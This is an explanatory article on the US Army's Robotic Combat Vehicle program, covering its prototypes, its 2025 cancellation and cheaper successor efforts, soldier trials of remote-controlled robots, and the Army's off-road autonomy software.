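# The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle Program and Ground Autonomy

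## The vehicles, from three variants to cancellation and a cheaper restart

The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) was an unmanned, armed ground vehicle that the US Army tried to develop between 2018 and 2025. Soldiers in another vehicle would drive it and fire its weapons by radio, and software would do some of the driving. The Army paid for two rounds of prototypes and halted the work in May 2025 without fielding a vehicle. Three months later, it asked industry for a much cheaper one.

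The program began in 2018, the same year the Army set up Army Futures Command to run its modernization. The command's Next Generation Combat Vehicle team, based in Warren, Michigan, wrote the requirements for new armored vehicles, including the RCV. In a 2020 article for the Army's acquisition magazine, two of the team's staff, Corey Richards and Maj. Cory Wallace, described how other offices handled the buying. The Ground Vehicle Systems Center, an Army laboratory near Detroit, devised the general strategy and ran simulations. The Army's contracting command negotiated and signed the agreements.

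To write the requirements, the team asked companies what they could build right away and asked soldiers what they would want if cost and physics were no limit. The team based the minimum requirements on the companies' answers and used the soldiers' answers in setting goals for later versions. In Detroit, soldiers also fought simulated battles with virtual prototypes, which helped the team rank the capabilities it wanted. The team sent draft requirements to industry in May 2019 and finished them in June.

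The Army intended the robots for two roles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. As "scouts" they would go ahead of crewed fighting vehicles, and as "escorts" they would deter ambushes and guard the flanks of armored columns. Crews in these positions are likely to meet the enemy first. *GVSC, NGCV CFT announces RCV Light and Medium award selections* (Van Pool, 2020) reports that Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who directed the Next Generation Combat Vehicle team, said the robots would give commanders "more time and space for decisions" and reduce the risk to soldiers. An earlier Army modernization program, Future Combat Systems, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, also included armed ground robots. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* lists it first among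 American setbacks with large unmanned ground vehicles.

### Three variants on paper

The Army's January 2019 campaign plan, which the Congressional Research Service obtained, described three vehicles that differed in weight, firepower, and how readily the Army would accept losing one.

| Variant | Weight | Transport | Weapons | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10 tons | One per helicopter | Self-defense systems, anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons | Expendable: the Army accepted its loss in combat |
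| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | One per C-130 transport plane | Enough to defeat light to medium armor | Durable: harder to destroy than the light variant |
| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | Two per C-17 transport plane | Direct-fire weapons able to defeat any known enemy armored vehicle | Nonexpendable: as survivable as a crewed vehicle |

Because the light variant was meant to be expendable, its price would have to be low enough for the Army to afford losses. Its other requirements were modest: Defense Daily reported that a 2019 draft called for a reconnaissance vehicle that could reach 25 miles per hour and carry at least 1,200 pounds. The heavier designs had shrunk a little by 2021, when *Army Takes Delivery of RCV Prototypes* (Heaton, 2021) listed the medium variant at under 15 tons and the heavy at 20 to 25 tons.

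### Two rounds of prototypes

In January 2020 the Army picked QinetiQ North America to build four light vehicles and Textron to build four medium ones. It used other transaction agreements, which are flexible prototype contracts that fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules. The process was quick by Army standards. Richards and Wallace counted eight months from a spreadsheet of desired requirements to signed agreements. The Army also supplied some of the equipment, most importantly the radio, which another Army laboratory had chosen after comparing ten. Because every bidder used the same radio, it could not cause price differences between bids.

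Heaton reported that QinetiQ's four vehicles had arrived by December 2020 and that the last of Textron's arrived in May 2021. The Army ordered no heavy prototypes. It fitted out four M113s, which are old tracked troop carriers, to stand in for robots with larger guns in the soldier trial planned for 2022.

All of this work was experimental, and the RCV was not yet a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for an acquisition with formal approval and its own funding. The date for deciding whether it should become one kept moving. In January 2020 the Army expected the trials to inform a decision in 2023. By May 2021 it described a third phase, with another soldier trial in fiscal 2026 and decisions about buying and fielding after that. Instead, the Army narrowed the program and opened a formal competition in 2023, well before any third phase.

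The Army began narrowing the program in its plans for the medium vehicle. *US Army 'defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development*, by Roque, quotes Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, telling the defense publisher Janes on 4 May that the medium variant "has, effectively, been deferred for now". The year was most likely 2022, because Roque treated that summer's soldier trial as still to come. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush repeated the point in August 2023, saying the light vehicle was "a necessary first step before going to larger platforms." The Army's March 2024 budget papers replaced the three variants with a single vehicle on a common chassis, which kept elements of the medium concept.

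In September 2023 the Army made second-round awards to four companies: McQ, Textron, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense. The awards were worth about $24.72 million in total, according to the Army's announcement, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes* (John, 2023). Each company was to deliver two prototypes by August 2024 for mobility tests and a session with soldiers. The Army then planned to choose one company in fiscal 2025, receive up to nine complete prototypes in fiscal 2026, decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip a first unit in fiscal 2028. The Program Executive Office for Ground Combat Systems, which manages armored vehicle programs, was now developing the RCV with the Next Generation Combat Vehicle team. Its product manager, Steve Herrick, called the awards the "official transition for us out of experimentation".

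The competition mainly covered the vehicle itself. The Army planned to get the weapons, sensors, radios and driving software separately, and some companies complained that it was assembling a robot piece by piece without telling them how the pieces would fit together. Army officials replied that they were spreading their risk, since relying on one supplier for everything might have tied them to the wrong system.

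In early March 2025, the trade publication Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron's Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* cited three unnamed sources who said Textron had won with its Ripsaw M3, a tracked vehicle with a flat deck for interchangeable equipment. An Army spokesperson declined to confirm it and called the matter an "ongoing competition until awards are finalized." No award followed, and the Army never officially announced Textron as the winner.

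### The halt of May 2025

On 1 May 2025, a day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on reforming the Army, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and the Army's chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, published a letter launching the Army Transformation Initiative. They promised to cancel programs whose products were "dated, late-to-need, overpriced, or difficult-to-maintain", but did not name the RCV. As part of the overhaul, Army Futures Command, under which the RCV had begun, was ordered to merge with Training and Doctrine Command and lost its separate headquarters.

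Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, the head of the ground combat office, wrote in an internal email the same day that "RCV will stop development". An industry source gave the passage to Breaking Defense, which published it in *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. Four other people said they had seen the email or knew of it, and three Army sources confirmed that the program would not go ahead.

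The reasons for the halt are less well documented than the halt itself. One unnamed official said Army leaders had marked the RCV for cutting around the time of the reported Textron selection in March, during a budget drill to move 8 percent of planned spending to higher priorities. If the official was right, the program was in trouble about two months before the Transformation Initiative, and the May letter was only the occasion for halting it. An unnamed Army source gave a second reason, saying the service still needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to "downselect just to one vendor and pay almost $3 million per copy." Another Army source backed the wish to reopen the field to industry. The Congressional Research Service repeats these statements with the word "reportedly", so its briefing is not independent confirmation.

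Public figures do give some support to the price, at least. Minadeo (2025), in *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year*, reported that in July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee put $19 million for six RCVs into its version of the annual defense policy bill, or roughly $3.2 million each. The 2023 awards come to about $3.1 million per prototype, but that money also paid for design work, so it is a poor guide to what a production vehicle would have cost. At around $3 million, the RCV was expensive to treat as expendable, which is how the Army had described the light variant six years earlier.

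The worry about depending on one vendor is harder to assess. The Army had designed the competition to end with a single winner and had said so in September 2023. But people were already questioning that design before the halt. In the January 2025 edition of its briefing, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask why the Army planned to pick one company in March when driving off road without a human was still an unsolved problem. Committing to a vehicle before the software worked was a real risk, and soldier trials had already shown how often a human had to step in. But the Army did not necessarily have to stop the vehicle work to avoid that risk, because it was buying the software under separate agreements.

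Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, told Driscoll at a 2025 hearing that he should review the cancellation, which she called "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. A year later, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Sen. Collins Questions Army Officials on Autonomous Vehicle Progress*, she called it "very shortsighted" and cited outside assessments that the Army was still years from fielding ground robots in quantity. Driscoll replied that he agreed with nearly all of her remarks on future warfare, and said the Army had long made mistakes with "closed" systems, meaning equipment built around one maker's proprietary design.

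Collins had a local stake. Howe & Howe, the Textron company that developed the Ripsaw, is in Waterboro, Maine, and a release from her office, posted on Capitol Releases, cites the Ripsaw as an example of the kind of vehicle a $44 million Marine Corps investment would support. Her complaint still has some merit, because the Army gave up a vehicle that four companies had competed to build and that it had planned to field in fiscal 2028. The Armed Services Committee members who wanted six RCVs hoped to preserve the program's lessons on autonomy rather than protect a factory.

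### A ceiling of $650,000

On 15 August 2025, the Army tried again with a request for information on an Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle (UGCRV), which asked companies what they could offer without committing the Army to anything. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* reported that the Army wanted prototypes for a "limited operational assessment" that would inform later production. Companies had two weeks to respond.

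The requirements appear in Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition*. Each vehicle had to cost less than $650,000 and carry more than 2,200 pounds. It had to reach at least 34 miles per hour on roads and 25 off them, travel at least 140 miles, and keep up with an armored brigade. It needed cameras, thermal sensors and microphones covering all directions. Soldiers would be able to drive it by teleoperation, that is, by plain remote control, and the Army also asked for software offering three further modes:

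- waypoint navigation, in which the vehicle drives itself through a series of points that a soldier has marked;
- leader-follower, in which it trails another vehicle;
- sentry mode, which the report of the request does not describe further but which normally means standing watch over an area.

The possible loads included defenses against drones, electronic warfare equipment and weapons that strike beyond the line of sight.

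The UGCRV's price ceiling is a little over a fifth of the RCV's price of almost $3 million. The comparison is rough because there is no public account of what either figure includes, and a bare vehicle costs much less than one with a weapon, sensors and a secure radio. Despite the lower price, the Army wanted a payload nearly double the 1,200 pounds it had sought from the light variant in 2019. It probably hoped to reduce the price by adapting vehicles that companies already made, given the word "commercial" in the UGCRV's name.

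### What the Army sought in 2026

Other projects seem to have absorbed UGCRV. In December 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said the service would organize its ground robots around single missions, such as breaching, reconnaissance and strike, and look for the right company for each. Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025), which reported the interview, described the plans for a robotic combat vehicle as "evolving". None of the award announcements of summer 2026 uses the UGCRV name. One page, IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, treats the effort as active in 2026, but IDGA is a conference organizer advertising an event, and its page still places UGCRV under Army Futures Command, a year after the order to merge that command. It is unclear whether the Army formally closed the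 effort.

Responsibility for ground robots also moved to a new buying office, the Capability Program Executive for Mission Autonomy, which the Army activated in February 2026 (John, 2026, *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy*). Its project manager for ground robots, Col. Ken Bernier, said he would give companies "problem statements" instead of a strict list of requirements, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Solicit Industry's Prototype Proposals This Summer*. In 2019, by contrast, the Army had fixed the weight, dimensions and means of transport before it asked for bids.

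Three sets of awards followed in July and August 2026.

| Effort | Job | Companies | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sustainment | Carrying supplies along dangerous routes with medium-sized robots | AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics, Stratom | 18-month contracts |
| Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability | Opening a way through minefields and obstacles | Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA, Overland AI | Trial with an Army unit in early 2027 |
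| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Resupplying infantry at the front and bringing out the wounded | American Rheinmetall, Forterra, HDT, Hendrick's Motorsports, Maren-Go, Overland AI | Four prototypes per company; trial with an Army unit in early 2027 |

The medium-lift robot grew out of the Medium Modular Equipment Transport, a concept from the Army's logistics branch. Defense Daily's *Army Interested In Developing Larger M-MET Logistics Ground Robot* describes it as a larger counterpart to the small carrier that already hauls gear for infantry squads. A mid-2025 notice, quoted in Shephard's *US Army moves towards calls for bids for medium UGV*, called for a vehicle that could supply units "in hostile environments" and help evacuate casualties. Bernier named the concept as a possible solution to the resupply problem, which Project Sustainment also took on. According to FW MAG's *US Army selects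 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, the project's five companies contribute different parts of a solution. For instance, AM General provides the vehicle, and Carnegie Robotics provides the sensors for perception and navigation.

Breaching is among the most dangerous tasks in land warfare because engineers must clear a lane while the enemy watches and shoots. In April 2025, before the RCV ended, the Army asked industry about a Breaching and Demolition Ground Engineer Robot that would find and clear mines, then check and mark the lane, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Army Eyes New Autonomous Breaching Vehicle With BaDGER Program* (2025). *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability* (John, 2026) reports that the companies in the 2026 effort propose anything from automated commercial machinery to purpose-built robots. The Army has not decided whether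 it will narrow the four to one, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program*, 2026).

The infantry effort has the most vehicles, with 24 prototypes, four from each of six companies. Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026) describes some entries that are close to civilian products, such as Overland AI's modified Polaris off-road buggy, which runs Overland's own driving software. For both this effort and the breaching robot, the Army says the unit trials of early 2027 will inform a production decision.

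None of the three efforts is for an armed scout. The nearest thing shown publicly in 2026 was a supply vehicle with optional weapons. *AUSA 2026* (Cazalet, 2026) describes rows of flat-decked, wheeled robots at the Army's main trade show that October, which exhibitors nicknamed "skateboards". AM General's, built on a Humvee chassis, can carry four pallets, and the company has also shown it with a 30 mm cannon, Stinger missiles and guided rockets for shooting down drones. Cazalet thinks the move from tracks to wheels was probably about cost, though the Army has not explained it. Even so, many American ground robots remain more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine is buying, as Croxton (2026) noted in November in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*.

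The new office's organization chart still includes the scouting mission. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) lists reconnaissance and screening, the old work of the "scouts" and "escorts", under the same team as breaching. It pairs that team with the 1st Cavalry Division, whose soldiers the Army had chosen to try out the RCV prototypes in 2022.

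## What soldier trials showed about remote control

The Army began a series of soldier trials in 2020. In the largest, in 2022, cavalry soldiers tried out the RCV prototypes. Soldiers mostly controlled the robots remotely, because the software could not yet drive well enough without them. They liked having a robot to scout ahead or hold a position. But they had to keep their own vehicle close behind the robot to maintain the radio link, and a 2024 trial needed more control vehicles than the Army had planned.

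### The control vehicle and its robots

The control vehicle was a modified Bradley, a tracked vehicle that normally carries infantry. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) describes its all-round cameras, touchscreens and remotely operated 25 mm gun. Six soldiers rode in it in 2020. By 2024 the crew was five, according to Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions*. One soldier drove the control vehicle, and the other four worked in pairs, a driver and a gunner for each robot.

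A radio link carried video from the robot's cameras to the crew and carried the crew's steering and firing commands back to the robot. Video uses far more of the link's capacity than commands do. When distance, trees or jamming weaken the signal, the link may no longer carry enough data for the crew to see where the robot is going.

Most of the trials used surrogates, which are existing vehicles fitted with remote controls. Some were M113 troop carriers. Others came from Project Origin, the Ground Vehicle Systems Center's fleet of small experimental robots, and stood in for the light RCV. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes the Origin as an upgraded version of the small carrier that hauls gear for infantry squads.

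| Trial | Soldiers | Vehicles | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, Colorado, summer 2020 | A platoon of the 4th Infantry Division | Four M113 surrogates, two control vehicles | Scouting, live fire |
| Fort Benning, Georgia, autumn 2020 | A company of the 28th Infantry Regiment | Four Project Origin surrogates, run by soldiers on foot | Advance, attack, defense |
| Fort Polk, Louisiana, September 2021 | 1st Battalion, 509th Infantry | Two Project Origin surrogates | Blocking roads and landing zones, scouting routes |
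| Hohenfels, Germany, May and June 2022 | 1st Battalion, 4th Infantry | Project Origin surrogates | Raids, breaching obstacles |
| Fort Hood, Texas, summer 2022 | 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry | 12 robots, six control vehicles | Reconnaissance, security |
| Fort Irwin, California, summer 2023 | The unit that plays the enemy there | Light RCV surrogates | Attack, defense, reconnaissance, security |
| Fort Irwin, March 2024 | A company of the 29th Infantry Regiment, with other units | RCV surrogates, including Project Origin vehicles | Attack on a mock village, mine clearing |
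| 2024 pilot, July to September | 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry | Four surrogates, with two control vehicles and later three | Reconnaissance, security |

Most public information about these trials comes from the Army's news service or from officials who worked on the program. The main outside review is *Next Generation Combat Vehicles* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Army officials told GAO that they wanted to learn whether the technology was feasible and to "fail fast" if it was not. But GAO published the review on 6 August 2020, the day Army leaders briefed reporters about the Fort Carson trial, so it contains no trial results. The Congressional Research Service was still quoting GAO's description of the experiments in May 2025. The Army also promised a third-party evaluation of the crews and robots at Fort Carson, but none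 appears to be public. Because the officials wanted the program to succeed, their admissions of trouble are more convincing than their praise.

### Good scouts and sentries

At Fort Carson the robots worked mainly as scouts. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman called their ability to spot enemy positions "exceptional" because the crew could stay under cover while the robot looked. He had expected training to take days, but soldiers needed about 30 minutes, according to Defense News' *Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado mountains* (2020). The weapons were less ready. Roque reported in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that the target-recognition software worked only when the robot stood still and that the guns needed better stabilization for rough ground. Coffman called the trial "100 percent successful", but only in the sense that the Army had learned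 from it.

Soldiers also could not feel or hear what a driver normally would. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* explained that a Humvee driver can tell when the vehicle is sinking into sand or about to roll over, but someone steering through a screen cannot. Sgt. Matthew Morris asked for a downward view on steep slopes. Soldiers also wanted to hear the robot in case its noise was giving it away. Jeffrey Langhout, director of the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, said the robot's sensors could not tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep.

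The Fort Benning trial had the most informative design. Infantry soldiers ran a set of missions without robots and later repeated them with four Origin vehicles. The U.S. Army's *'Game Changer' for RCVs at Fort Benning* (2020) reports that the robots helped a great deal in defense, which the Origin team had not expected. They were much less useful moving alongside a rifle platoon in terrain that suits soldiers on foot, and the team had expected them to do poorly in dense vegetation. The Army's account gives no measurements, and practice may explain part of any improvement because the missions with robots came second.

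Later trials supported the finding about defense. At Fort Polk, two Origins blocked an important intersection for 36 hours, running quietly on batteries and giving off little heat (Heaton, 2021, *Project Origin robotic vehicles join JRTC rotation in historic first*). The Army said this freed soldiers for other missions. But four operators and a sergeant ran the two robots, so the saving depends on how many soldiers would otherwise have held the intersection, which the Army did not say. In Germany, soldiers playing the enemy used an Origin to fill a helicopter refueling point with smoke, and the Apaches there could not take off to stop an air assault until the smoke cleared (Aliotta, 2022, *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise*).

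The Army planned to use 18 vehicles at Fort Hood, according to Inside Defense: four robots of each of the three variants, and six control vehicles. All 18 seem to have taken part. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, counted 12 robots and six control vehicles across four platoons. In 2020 the Army had scheduled the trial for late 2021, but it took place later.

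Maj. Cory Wallace said the Army had designed the Fort Hood trial to expose the prototypes' weaknesses. Kevin Mills, an official at the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, told Osborn that soldiers "definitely didn't hold back when things didn't work" (*Army Test Fires .50-Cal and Javelin Anti-Tank Missile From Emerging Robot*, 2022). Their complaints are mostly missing from the Army's published accounts. *Cavalry troopers explore future of robotics at Fort Hood* (Franklin, 2022) reported that soldiers expected the robots to reduce risk and give them a better picture of the battlefield. Neither Franklin nor Aliotta gave figures for breakdowns or lost radio links.

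At Fort Irwin in 2023, platoons of robots joined the unit that plays the enemy in training. The clearest published lesson was that soldiers preferred a laptop, keyboard and mouse to an elaborate racing-style steering wheel, according to DefenseScoop's *'The simpler, the better'*. However, soldiers do not always perform best with the controls they prefer. Cheng (2025), in *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers*, had 20 soldiers try eight controllers in an Army laboratory. For gunnery, they preferred one controller but destroyed targets faster with another. The study is small, but it matters because the program's staff said that soldier feedback had defined every requirement.

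The March 2024 exercise at Fort Irwin came closest to the Army's aim of letting robots meet the enemy first. Robots fired machine guns to cover troops moving into a mock village, and Young and Winstead report that the ground robots drew fire away from soldiers. But riflemen often opened fire too early, before the robots could make contact. Defense News' *The robots are coming* (2024) also describes technical failures. A robot launched a mine-clearing line charge, a string of explosives used to clear a path through a minefield, but it did not explode as intended. The Army also jammed its own signals, and a swarm of friendly drones fell out of the sky. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was optimistic about units that combine soldiers and robots but said they could take longer to build than the Army expected.

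### Too close to the enemy

In the same exercise, the control vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 meters of the robots in open country, and trees or buildings could cut that to 500, Army sources told Breaking Defense. Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman, who led the Next Generation Combat Vehicle team until July 2024, wanted the soldiers further back, saying that control vehicles within range of enemy cannon and anti-tank missiles "are very vulnerable".

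These distances were no better than those at Fort Carson in 2020, where crews controlled robots at up to 2,000 meters but struggled in dense forest. Coffman said at the time that new waveforms, which are ways of encoding data in a radio signal, had almost doubled the range. He also admitted to trouble beyond 1,000 meters, according to Overt Defense's *US Army Robotic Combat Vehicle Live Fire Successful*. The comparison is rough because the vehicles and terrain differed, but there is no sign of a large gain in four years.

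Coffman worried less than Norman about the distance, which he compared with the spacing of American units rather than the reach of enemy weapons. He pointed out in 2020 that the platoons of a company rarely spread out over five kilometers, so a robot two kilometers ahead would let a commander decide before the enemy could. A robot can give useful early warning even when its crew is within range of a missile. But the Army had justified the RCV largely as a way to reduce the risk to soldiers, and for that purpose Norman's comparison with enemy weapons matters more.

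An enemy can also try to jam the link. Coffman said the radios could switch to another band when the Army attacked its own link at Fort Carson. In 2021, engineers tested radios again in urban, open and wooded terrain in New Jersey. The U.S. Army's *Army Engineers Field-Test Robotic Combat Vehicle Communications* (2021) reports that directional antennas strengthened the signal toward friendly vehicles and helped block jammers. The amount of jamming the link could withstand is not public.

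### Three control vehicles for four robots

At Fort Carson and Fort Hood, the Army used one control vehicle for every two robots. It planned the same ratio for the July 2024 pilot, in which a cavalry platoon used two control vehicles and four robots. Army Armor School commandant Brig. Gen. Chad Chalfont said the platoon needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively and to work across different radio networks (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*). The unit reorganized and took three control vehicles to Fort Irwin in September. A subheading in Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* mistakenly gives the ratio as three control vehicles for every two robots, though the article itself describes four robots.

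The Army did not say how many soldiers rode in each vehicle. If each carried five, as in March, the platoon needed 15 soldiers instead of 10, or almost four per robot instead of two and a half. The third vehicle may have carried fewer, but the change still put more people near the front, even though the robots were meant to keep people away from it.

Army leaders had hoped to need fewer people. The U.S. Army's *Initial prototypes for Next-Gen Combat Vehicle to focus on manned-unmanned teaming* described early plans for one soldier to eventually control several robots. Breaking Defense's *Gen Z gamers help Army race towards robotic future force* (2023) reported that Maj. Gen. Curtis Buzzard, who ran the Army's infantry and armor schools, suggested people might be overemphasizing the danger of mental overload in young soldiers, who were used to watching several things at once. The pilot is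 some evidence against that optimism, although driving and shooting were probably only part of the load. The platoon also had to learn to talk among its own vehicles while reporting to the company commander, Chalfont said, and better driving software would not remove that work.

### Delay, and what the remedies cost

The video a remote driver sees and the commands the driver sends both arrive slightly late. At 20 miles per hour, a vehicle covers about 2.2 meters in 250 milliseconds. A driver who steers, sees no response and steers again may turn the robot too far. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean of the ground combat office thought such a delay would not matter in most situations. It could matter when the crew was moving fast in an attack and about to fire, because the round might miss its target and hit something else.

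The delay makes the limited range harder to fix. Jimi Henderson of Silvus Technologies, which had supplied the RCV's radios since 2020, proposed combining several antennas with a waveform that splits the data across many narrow frequencies, so that the signal can "bounce around corners" and pass through foliage more easily. This should add little delay. But Henderson acknowledged that every radio has a maximum range and that obstacles shorten it, so the crew would still have to follow the vehicle fairly closely.

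Another option was a mesh network, in which each radio repeats its neighbors' signals so the crew doesn't need a direct line to the robot. Each repeat uses radio capacity and adds some delay. The network also needs a relay between the crew and the robot, where the enemy may find it. A drone can serve as the relay. Young and Winstead found that drones extended the robots' range in March 2024, and they wanted one dedicated to relaying signals. The gain may be modest, though. In 2020 Coffman expected only 1,500 to 2,000 meters "on a good day" with drones tethered to the vehicles.

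Satellites would remove the limit on distance, and one Army source told Breaking Defense that adding a Starlink terminal would not be "horribly hard". Dean objected that a satellite link might raise the delay above about 250 milliseconds. A signal takes about 240 milliseconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometers high, and back down. Starlink's satellites fly at a few hundred kilometers, so the same trip takes only a few milliseconds, and most of the delay would come from processing and relaying the video. Dean's objection therefore probably applies less to Starlink than to satellites in high orbits.

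Even with these remedies, the robots still compete with other units for bandwidth. Dean wanted video about as sharp as 4K television, with very little delay. Norman said the Army could not reserve a whole section of its network for robots. He suggested mixing satellite and direct links, and letting crews and robots transmit almost nothing when they had little to exchange, but a robot that depends on remote control cannot drive during those periods.

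### Smaller first jobs

By July 2024 the Army was considering easier work for the first RCVs. Dean thought they might begin by laying smoke to hide soldiers. An industry source suggested clearing mines with a line charge, or posting a robot armed with a Javelin anti-tank missile two kilometers from a fixed site to watch for approaching vehicles and fire on them.

These jobs involve less driving under fire than attacking or scouting ahead of an armored column, and the missile outpost involves almost none once the robot is in place. The trials offered some support for them. Smoke worked well in Germany, and the roadblock at Fort Polk was much like the proposed outpost. The case for mine clearing was weaker after the failed charge at Fort Irwin. The Army used robots in a practice breach there in March 2025. Its *Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* calls the mixed force of soldiers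 and machines "crucial to survivability and lethality", but that is the Army's judgment of its own exercise.

Laying smoke fell far short of the armed scouting that the Army had intended the robots to do. Remote control would also have limited how many robots a unit could use. An industry source told Breaking Defense that a unit could not move ten robots to a position and give them several tasks over the radio link. "The robots are going to have to make their own decision about terrain," the source said.

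## The Army's own driving software and the turn to commercial suppliers

For more than 12 years, the Ground Vehicle Systems Center developed the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), software to let a vehicle make such decisions without a driver. The Army planned to use RTK in the RCV. Companies complained that they had better products, and a Senate committee agreed. By December 2025 the Army had dropped RTK and was paying companies to fit their own software to Army vehicles. It is still hard to tell whether commercial software drives better off road, because most public claims about it come from the companies selling it.

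### How a vehicle drives itself off road

Designs differ, but off-road autonomy software typically repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the surroundings. Cameras record color and texture, radar detects large objects through dust, and lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Satellite navigation and motion sensors track the vehicle's own position.
2. The software combines the readings into a map of the nearby ground, often a grid of small squares.
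3. It gives each square a cost. Steep, rough or soft ground gets a high cost, and the software rules out walls and cliffs altogether.
4. It adds up the costs along many possible paths and picks the cheapest.
5. It turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.
6. If every path costs too much, or the sensor readings are too poor, the vehicle stops or hands control back to a human.

Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 5 points per meter to a rough field and 1 point per meter to a firm track. A 30-meter shortcut across the field totals 150 points and a 60-meter detour on the track totals 60, so the vehicle takes the detour. If the software wrongly gives the field 1 point per meter, the shortcut totals only 30, and the vehicle takes it and may get stuck. Most of the difficulty of driving off road is in setting these penalties correctly.

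Water is one problem because neither laser sensors nor cameras measure its depth. Laser light mostly reflects away from a still puddle or is lost in it, and a camera may record only a reflection of the sky. The robots at Fort Carson in 2020 therefore could not tell a shallow puddle from a deep one.

A ditch is hard to detect because most of it lies below the line of sight. If a lidar is two meters above flat ground and a ditch one meter wide begins 20 meters ahead, a laser pulse that just clears the near edge is descending 10 centimeters per meter, so it hits the far wall 10 centimeters below the top. The lidar measures only that top 10 centimeters, whether the ditch is half a meter deep or three. A rock one meter high at the same distance fills about ten times as much of the sensor's view. At 20 miles per hour, the vehicle reaches the ditch from 20 meters away in a little over two seconds.

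Tall grass causes the opposite error. Laser pulses bounce off the blades, so grass that a vehicle could drive through looks like a solid wall on the map. The software has to recognize it as grass, usually from camera images, and even then the grass may hide a stump. Cautious settings make the vehicle stop repeatedly when the way is clear, but with less cautious ones it will eventually hit the stump.

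A speaker at a conference in Colorado called military robots "brittle", meaning that they tend to stop because they cannot find their own way, according to the magazine article *Robotic Combat Vehicles*. They have improved since the early trials. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* reports that Udam Silva, who manages a research program on off-road driving at the Army Research Laboratory, said its vehicles could now cross dense vegetation "at operational speeds". But Silva was describing a program that Silva manages, and a research vehicle doesn't have to meet the same standard as one that soldiers must rely on.

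### RTK and its tests

RTK was a government-owned library of functions like these, which the Army could combine to suit different vehicles. The Ground Vehicle Systems Center wrote it with help from companies and other government laboratories, and later renamed it Army Robotic Common Software. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean of the ground combat office described it as a toolkit in which each tool could be "some software company's product". The Army planned to use the same toolkit in other robots.

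RTK got its first real test only in 2023, at a base in Kuwait, according to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach*, which drew on more than a dozen Army and industry sources. In 2024 the Army tried a newer version on highways in Saudi Arabia, in a convoy of trucks equipped to follow a lead vehicle. The trucks drove well at first, but when their radar or lidar detected a speed bump or a bridge, the software treated it as an obstacle, and the truck stopped or dropped out of robotic mode.

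Capt. Nathan Amos, who oversaw transport vehicles for the Army's Middle East command, said the software had "a lot of, kind of, bugs". A safety operator had to sit behind the wheel at all times, and the trucks had to travel at reduced speed with escorts. Amos thought many of the errors came from mismatches between the software and hardware. Michael Cadieux, director of the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, confirmed the problems and said the center's engineers were refining the rules for when a truck should stop.

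The convoy is only weak evidence of how RTK would have driven an RCV, because the trucks stayed on roads and used a system the Army was already retiring. But driving on roads is easier than driving off them. Mistaking a bridge for an obstacle is also much the same error as mistaking grass for a wall, and a vehicle has far more chances to make that error off road.

The Army was also looking at commercial software that summer. In June 2024 its researchers held a field experiment with Overland AI, a Seattle startup, to test the company's driving software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026). Dean said the Army had also asked four companies to demonstrate off-road navigation at Fort Cavazos, as Fort Hood was then known, to "benchmark" what industry had to offer. No results from either event seem to be public.

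In November 2024 Dean said the current technology was "not that great" and required "a lot of interventions where the soldier has to step in" (Minadeo, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*, 2024). He had defended RTK, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults. If the Fort Cavazos demonstrations went ahead, he had probably also heard how the commercial software performed, and his remark may have applied to both.

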